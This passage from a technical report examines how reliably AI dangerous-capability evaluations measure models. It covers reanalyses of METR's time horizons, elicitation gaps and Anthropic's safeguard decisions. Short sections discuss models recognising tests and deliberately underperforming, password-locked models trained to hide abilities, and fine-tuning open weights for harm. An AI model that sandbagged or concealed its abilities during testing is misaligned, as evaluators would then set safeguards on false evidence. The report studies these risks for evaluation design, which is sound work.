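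Under the expected-cost rule, competition can have this effect even if nobody is dishonest. If a rival's approaching release makes a false alarm three times as costly to the developer, the developer's cut-off rises from 5% to about 14%, so it would not add safeguards in the ten-task example. A developer can make this less likely by setting the cost ratio before it sees the results and counting the public's losses as well as its own.

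## What reanalysis of METR's task suite shows

METR publishes the results of individual attempts at the tasks in its main suite, so outsiders can repeat its analysis under different assumptions. It summarizes an AI model's performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

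### From 228 tasks to one number

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in 79 families, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two statisticians, reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

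METR then runs the AI model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task of length t, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, the model should complete one in five tasks that take a person 120 hours.

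Similar tasks shouldn't all count in full, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The design-effect formula would match this weighting if results had a correlation of 0.2 within a family of 16, or 0.33 within a family of four. Nguyen and Fithian call the weighting a heuristic and estimate the differences between families from the data. Dropping the weights changes METR's horizons by less than 10%, so the choice matters little here.

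METR gets its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The method correctly treats the choice of tasks as a source of uncertainty, but it breaks down when a model fails very few tasks. If a model's only failures were in three of 80 families, about 5% of resamples would leave out all three. The model would have a perfect score in those resamples, and the interval would have no upper end.

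### When the long tasks run out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The extra tasks noticeably narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but the intervals for the next models were wider again.

| AI model | Tasks in the suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
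| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 228 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR measured Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

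Five tasks are too few to rule out much. If a model failed all five and the tasks were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate at that length would be 45%, just low enough to put its 50% horizon below 16 hours. If it solved one of the five, the bound would be 66%, too high to do that. METR can go beyond this only by assuming that the curve fitted to shorter tasks keeps the same shape for longer ones. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper ends of its intervals, 55 and 66 hours, are extrapolations.

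The lower ends of the intervals have much better support. If a framework's threshold were a horizon of four hours, these results would be good evidence that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both crossed it. If the threshold were 40 hours, both models' intervals would include it, and the developer couldn't rule out that either model had crossed it.

METR has since built longer tasks. In April 2026 it reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. These results show that models can do some very long tasks, but not how often they would succeed at others of that length. In November Kinniment and colleagues published the update to the main suite described in the first section, which also added more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*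 (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, if a suite's longest tasks were four times the best model's horizon, the horizon would reach their length in about seven months.

### Changing the analysis

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its method and published a study by Alexander Barry of how much other choices in the method would change the results. The error was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

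Barry then fitted the data in eleven other ways, including curves with thicker tails, methods that assume no particular curve, and a beta-binomial version that allows for correlated attempts. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

The logistic curve is sensitive because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which AI models occasionally fail. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts against the curve about as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Fitting the curve to these failures therefore gives it a shallower slope, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell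 from 12 hours to 9. This is awkward for a danger test, because a model could drop below a threshold by getting better at trivial tasks.

The choice of tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most AI models, but reduced it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, five tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four of them, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

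Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry suspects that the model is just unusually good at optimisation problems like these. If so, leaving the tasks out gives the wrong answer for a threshold on automated AI research, because they are among the suite's most relevant tasks for that threshold. They have the same effect as task 10 in the ten-task example.

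Most of the alternative analyses stay within the published intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The January enlargement of the suite gives some independent evidence of this. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, so an entirely new suite could have moved the estimates further.

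### One slope for every AI model

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each AI model. Barry tested this by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting each model's results on the missing family. Pulling each model's slope towards the average improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them further. Giving every model the same slope, which is the strongest possible pull, produced the lowest error of any method on both measures.

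In the terms used earlier, this is complete pooling of the slope and no pooling of the horizon. AI models' true slopes may differ, but the result shows that even with more than 200 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model introduces more error than ignoring any real differences. A developer with ten tasks can't realistically estimate a slope from them and should use one estimated from a larger suite.

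Sharing a slope can change a developer's decision. It lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes, so the point estimate would exceed a 10-hour threshold only without the shared slope. The cross-validation supports the lower figure, but only weakly, because it averages over all task lengths and the suite has few tasks in the range where the two curves for Opus 4.6 differ most.

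Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with their own test. A shared slope predicted held-out families better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, also shared by all AI models, which did better still on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

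Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a safety buffer is defined as a fraction of a time horizon, the same fraction could represent a large difference in ability at one length and almost none at another. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, the range a developer most needs to understand when setting a threshold for future models.

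The reanalysis also measured how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated. If attempts were independent after accounting for task length, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model on one task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. The reanalysis uses a statistical model that includes this correlation and gives less weight to extra attempts.

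### How long the tasks really take

METR's standard intervals treat each task's length as exactly known. Barry's study for METR found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates were within a factor of 4. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so the errors are largest for the longest tasks, which are also the fewest in the suite.

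Random errors of this kind probably make strong AI models look better than they are. In any noisy set of measurements, the largest values tend to be overestimates, so some of the "20-hour" tasks that a model solves are probably shorter. Barry tried two corrections. The first capped every task at eight hours, which cut recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, with the standard curve, but by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, with the shared slope.

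The agreement between those two figures is mildly reassuring, but the correction is very uncertain. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise lowers some estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5.2 hours, just below the published interval. METR's interval is wide enough to cover the effect of most single changes to the analysis, but it may not cover several changes that shift the estimate in the same direction.

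METR's omission of failed human attempts has the opposite effect, since someone giving up after six hours is evidence that a task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is plausible because METR says its contractors probably take longer than people doing the same work in their normal jobs, who have more context.

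### What the critics dispute

Critics of METR's graph often point out that it includes few long tasks, and METR largely agrees. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author on the original paper, wrote in January 2026 that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Kwa argues that the paper set out to measure the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any one model. Building and timing tasks was so expensive that the team did only as much as a reliable trend required. Because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, fairly large errors in the human times hardly affect the estimated growth rate.

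The reanalysis supports this defence. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. The reanalysis did not test whether METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which could make the trend wrong too.

But a danger threshold is a level, and a developer can't determine from a reliable trend alone whether a particular model has crossed it. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level equals almost five months of progress. The developer could believe it had that long to prepare safeguards when it had no time left. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. Kwa notes that different models' results on the same tasks are correlated, which reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the models. A developer could use such a comparison to check whether a new model is clearly weaker than one it has already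 judged safe.

Other critics argue that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts derived from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam made the forecasts by converting scores on a separate capability index into METR horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Employees may also give the models some impossible tasks, which would lower the internal figures.

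Even so, the direction of the gap is believable. METR itself says that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Horizons also vary by field, and Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. In METR's November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

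This matters more for some dangers than for others. An attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked, so tidy, automatically scored tasks may represent parts of a cyberattack reasonably well. They represent AI research less well, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. A developer that relied on METR's suite alone to set off an AI research threshold would probably raise more false alarms.

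### From a curve to a danger level

A 50% success rate has no special connection to danger, though it is a convenient point on the curve. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, groups its tasks into difficulty levels and calculates the model's success rate at each. Its paper *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes defining the capability level as the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a different figure set in advance, such as 10%.

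Requiring only a low success rate makes sense when an attacker can try many times, but it makes the estimate much less stable. For Opus 4.6, METR's curve with a separate slope falls to 10% at a task length of roughly 480 hours, while the curve with a shared slope falls to 10% at about 115 hours. These estimates differ by a factor of about four, compared with less than 1.5 at the 50% level, and both far exceed the length of the longest task.

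Irregular's method doesn't need a formula for the curve, so it avoids this extrapolation if experts can build tasks at the right level of difficulty. But it needs enough tasks at each level. Getting the upper bound on the success rate below 10% takes 29 straight failures on independent tasks. At the other end of the scale, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Irregular recommends running each task several times, but its description doesn't include a way to calculate an interval.

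Irregular also separates capability measurement from threat modelling, the work of determining what combination of abilities an attack would require. Its example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write convincing phishing messages poses little risk of this kind. If it can also exploit weaknesses and move between machines, even at a basic level, the risk is much greater, and no single curve can represent that combination of abilities.

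Nguyen and Fithian list five questions whose answers determine whether a time horizon measures what people want it to measure. They assume that the answer to the first three is yes, the first being whether the tasks are representative of real ones. They use the data to test only the last two, which are whether human time predicts difficulty for AI and whether it does so equally well at every task length. Refitting the same results can show that a conclusion depends on five research tasks or on the shape of a curve, but not whether a model that solves those tasks could carry out an attack. To judge that, a developer needs a threat model and, where it can safely get them, results from work much closer to a real attack.

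## Experiments on how elicitation changes the result

Each score so far, including METR's, came from running the model in one way, with a particular choice of prompts, tools, stopping point and scaffold (the agent software that turns the model's text into actions). Elicitation means making these choices, and sometimes training the model further, so that the model shows its full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measures and the best a capable user could obtain.

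*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. Nobody knows the best score a model could get, so researchers can't measure the full gap between that score and a test result. But they can hold the model and tasks fixed, vary the elicitation and measure how much the score changes.

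### Computing budgets

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can process in one attempt, mainly to control costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular raised their caps on cyberattack tasks, and AISI reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, far less than an expert-built task.

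AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

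In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens outside cybersecurity. They ran six models on five benchmarks, using the same simple agent software and ten attempts per task. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
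|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and FrontierMath had only twelve tasks. The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence that budgets don't matter there, because the largest budget was only about a third above the usual one. HealthBench provides stronger evidence of no effect, because scores hardly changed when the budget rose more than 600-fold.

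AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, tight caps on computing are a bigger problem for tests of hacking than for tests of written medical or biological advice. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a cap that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

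### Prompts and repeated attempts

The effects of small prompt changes can be easy to misread. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) compared coding agents that were told their token limit with agents that were given an irrelevant sentence instead. Enforcing the limit lowered success by 20 points, but telling agents about it had no more effect than the irrelevant sentence. Adding the irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 points compared with adding nothing. An evaluator who compared a new prompt with no prompt could therefore credit its wording with a gain that an irrelevant sentence would also have produced. The agents tested were weaker than frontier models, which may respond differently.

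Letting models submit more than one answer in an attempt had a more consistent effect. When McFadyen and colleagues did this, success rose on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain there was 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they didn't. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, which overstates the success rate for someone who can't recognise a correct answer.

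Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how far an attacker could improve one fixed system with little money. They started with an open-weight coding model and tried five methods:

- making more attempts
- allowing more steps per attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- training it on its own successful attempts
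- having it redesign the agent software's workflow

The researchers developed the improvements on 54 hacking tasks and measured the results on 36 others. Eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting level, although additional attempts and steps helped less and less. A similar relative gain would raise the score in the ten-task example from 15% to 21%. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, so the gain on expert-built tasks could be quite different. Retrying works only when the attacker can start over. For example, a login page that locks an account after several failures may not allow a second attempt.

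### Agent software

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three kinds of agent software on 139 tasks, with three attempts at each. One kind was a simple loop that alternated between reasoning and acting. The other two made the model plan first, and one of them also had it rate its own progress.

The largest difference between the highest and lowest scores from the three programs was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software defect, which mainly hit the two more structured programs. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools, so the structure of the software may not explain all of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the differences were 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. These figures probably overstate the software's effect,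 because the gap between the highest and lowest of three noisy scores is positive even when the software makes no difference.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their software, but the data did not support this. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured software, so a developer can't assume that the elicitation gap will shrink as its models improve.

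METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between METR's own agent software and two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on METR's main task suite. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's software in 50.7% of bootstrap resamples, while Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

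This is good evidence against the complaint that METR badly underestimated these two models by not using the commercial tools, but weaker evidence that agent software doesn't matter. Those tools are made mostly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also described its adaptations of both tools as rough.

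Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent scores, and found that on the GAIA benchmark the same agent software could help one model and hurt another. But on a benchmark of scientific programming, one specialised program improved every model's score. An evaluator who reuses the software that worked best for an old model may therefore handicap a new one.

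### Further training

Someone who has a model's weights can train it to be more dangerous. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous such training could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields.

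According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used its own advanced training methods, which few attackers could have matched at the time, so the test was much stronger than prompting alone. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, and attackers can keep applying new methods to released weights for years.

Researchers can also test elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how much of it different methods of further training could recover without the password. Training on answers from a weak model raised a locked model's accuracy above the weak model's own, so an evaluator may be able to bring out an ability without having examples at that level of skill.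 Abilities that developers haven't deliberately hidden could be easier or harder to recover.

### How much depends on the set-up

These experiments used different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined into one typical gap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) instead used 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. It defines reliability as the share of this variation that reflects lasting differences between the things a benchmark ranks, so a reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no noise.

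On the nine benchmarks the study analysed separately, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and agent software, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves across different software. The study also estimated, on the same scale, how far two kinds of software would agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.852 on a set about reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had results from only two or three kinds of software. The 95% interval for the web-browsing figure, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

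For J tasks and K kinds of software, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/J + V(model × software)/K + V(rest)/(JK)]

Here V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × task) measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and V(model × software) measures how much it changes with the software. V(rest) is the remaining noise. As the number of tasks, J, grows, the terms divided by J shrink toward zero, but V(model × software)/K stays the same. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On the web-browsing benchmark, which already had 300 tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

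The benchmarks already had between 33 and 307 tasks each, so the 0.097 is the most they could gain from adding more. A developer with only ten tasks would probably gain much more from building new ones.

Pooling different benchmarks helped more than adding tasks to one. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, 83% less than running everything. These figures are for ranking models on agent tasks in general. A developer with a hacking threshold could usefully pool several hacking benchmarks, but customer-service tasks would mostly measure something other than hacking.

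Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also requires reliable scores, not just a reliable ranking. If a kind of software lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but some models may drop below the threshold. The study found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Where extra money goes

A developer testing one model can extend the earlier variance formula, which covered only tasks and attempts. Suppose it runs each of J tasks n times with each of K set-ups, where a set-up is a particular combination of software, prompts and budget. The variance of the average is

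V(task)/J + V(set-up)/K + V(task × set-up)/(JK) + V(attempt)/(JKn)

V(task) and V(attempt) cover variation between tasks and between attempts, as before. V(set-up) measures how much set-ups differ in overall quality, and V(task × set-up) measures how much particular set-ups suit particular tasks. Running more attempts still reduces only the last term. Adding a set-up reduces every term except V(task)/J, and adding a task reduces every term except V(set-up)/K.

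The ten-task example used only one set-up, so we can't use its data to estimate how much set-ups differ. The table instead uses assumed standard deviations of 5 percentage points for the set-ups' overall quality and about 14 points for how well they suit individual tasks. The four middle columns give the terms of the formula in squared percentage points.

| Design | Task | Set-up | Task × set-up | Attempt | Standard error, in points |
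|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 set-up, 8 attempts | 51 | 25 | 20 | 8 | 10.2 |
| 10 tasks, 1 set-up, 16 attempts | 51 | 25 | 20 | 4 | 10.0 |
| 10 tasks, 4 set-ups, 2 attempts | 51 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 20 tasks, 1 set-up, 4 attempts | 26 | 25 | 10 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 20 tasks, 4 set-ups, 1 attempt | 26 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

The original design's standard error is 10.2 points here, up from 8.9, because it now includes uncertainty about the choice of set-up. At Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, doubling the attempts would cost about $22,600 and reduce the standard error by only 0.2 points. Ten more tasks would cost about $182,000 in human runs alone. Using four set-ups with two attempts each would reduce the standard error almost as much as adding those tasks, without any extra runs, but someone would have to build the other three set-ups. New tasks would have a clearer advantage if set-ups differed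 less than they do here.

### Error in one direction

The variance formula treats set-ups as random draws. But a danger threshold usually concerns what a capable attacker could achieve, and such an attacker would look for the best set-up. An evaluator who uses an average set-up will therefore tend to score the model too low. Adding tasks and attempts makes the score more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

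In the ten-task example, if better elicitation would raise the model's score from 15% to 20%, the chance that the model is above the threshold rises from about 6% to about 15%, ignoring variation between set-ups. Safeguards are then worth adding if a missed capability is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than about 16 times. If better elicitation would add ten points instead of five, the chance rises to about 29%. A developer who thinks gains of zero, five and ten points are equally likely should average the three chances, which gives about 17%.

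A gap of five percentage points is small compared with several of the experimental results. AISI illustrated why budgets matter with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the rise were steady, each doubling of the budget would add about five points. A developer can check whether the budget is too small by plotting the success rate against it. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

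A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. Recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even if the model never mentions it, so the absence of such comments in its reasoning doesn't rule the problem out. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance. Underperformance caused by recognising a test adds to the elicitation gap, and trying more prompts may not reveal it if the model recognises those as tests too.

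### Choosing the best set-up

Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it with several kinds of software and taking the best result. This suits a danger threshold better than averaging, because an attacker needs only one good set-up. But the highest score is also likely to have benefited from luck.

Suppose a developer tries five equally good set-ups on the ten tasks, with eight attempts per task. The difficulty of the tasks affects all five scores alike, but the other two sources of noise affect each score separately. Under the table's assumptions, these two sources give each score a standard deviation of about 5.3 points around the common level. The highest of the five scores will therefore be about 6 points too high on average, and the developer could easily mistake this chance increase for having closed a five-point elicitation gap.

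The remedy is to choose the set-up on some tasks and measure its performance on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70% to 80%, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. It adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage.

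With ten expert-built tasks, those percentages would leave only two or three for the final test. Even if the model failed all three, the exact upper bound on its success rate would be 63%. The developer would do better to tune on similar public benchmarks or retired tasks and keep all ten new tasks for the final measurement. If nothing similar exists, it can choose the best set-up using nine tasks, score that set-up on the tenth, and repeat this with each task left out in turn. The average of the ten scores reflects how well the whole selection process works on a task that wasn't used to choose the set-up.

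The developer should also record every set-up it tried, because luck is likely to inflate the best of twenty scores more than the best of three. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for researchers to report both negative and positive results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

A held-out score is a fair estimate for the set-up the developer chose, but another set-up may be better, including one the developer rejected. The uncorrected best score is, on average, at least as high as the true success rate of the best set-up tried. A developer much more worried about missing a capability than about a false alarm can therefore use it as a cautious first check. If even that score is below the level that triggers safeguards, luck in choosing the set-up doesn't explain the low result. The developer still has to allow for the small number of tasks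 and for better set-ups that nobody tried.

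## Anthropic's threshold decisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has several times had to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold when its test results were inconclusive. Until 2026, its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security controls against theft of the model's weights. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it hadn't shown that the model did.

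Anthropic (2026) later called this kind of case a "zone of ambiguity". By then its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

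Anthropic doesn't give a probability that a model in this zone is over the threshold, but it didn't need a precise one to make the decision. The company says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. If missing a dangerous capability is 50 times as bad as using unnecessary classifiers, the expected-cost rule favours using classifiers whenever the probability of being over the threshold is above about 2%. That probability is likely higher than 2% when a developer can't make a strong case that the risk is low. Anthropic chose to risk a false alarm rather than a missed capability, which was sensible given the reasonable cost of the safeguards.

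However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't cover one stream of contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, eleven months after the decision. Anthropic disclosed this itself. The added risk was probably modest, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic. But a developer that wrongly assumes its safeguards run everywhere will overestimate how much protection they provide.

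### A trial with virology experts

The next biological threshold concerned raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. To assess it, Anthropic relied partly on an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report it publishes with a model) describes the trial. PhD-level experts had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the protocols were scored partly by counting critical failures, up to 18.

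| Model helping the group | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Groups with more time scored higher and had fewer critical failures, so these results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the extra days. They are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may explain some of the differences. Its text gives averages but not the number of participants, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

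Anthropic originally set a limit of 4.5 critical failures, and would treat a lower average from a group using the model as an important sign of growing capability. After earlier rounds of the trial, it lowered the limit to 1.8 because experts advised that this better matched the obstacles people face when turning a written protocol into laboratory work. None of the groups using the three models in the table averaged below either limit, so the change didn't affect the verdicts on those models. But models can now improve much more before reaching the limit. For Opus 4.5, the margin grew from 1.1 failures to 3.8. The expert advice may be right, but the change makes Anthropic more likely to miss a capability, and it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it before seeing any results.

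Unlike the trial, the automated biology tests suggested that Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold. It was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower limit on all six short computational-biology tasks, and it beat human experts on a separate benchmark. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on the trial and on the findings of more than a dozen experts who probed the model. They found it useful for fast, broad research but not consistently capable of new biological insights.

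Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the case was less clear than it would like. One reason was that it didn't know enough about the likely attackers or what they would need, which more participants in the trial would not have fixed.

### The AI-research tasks run out

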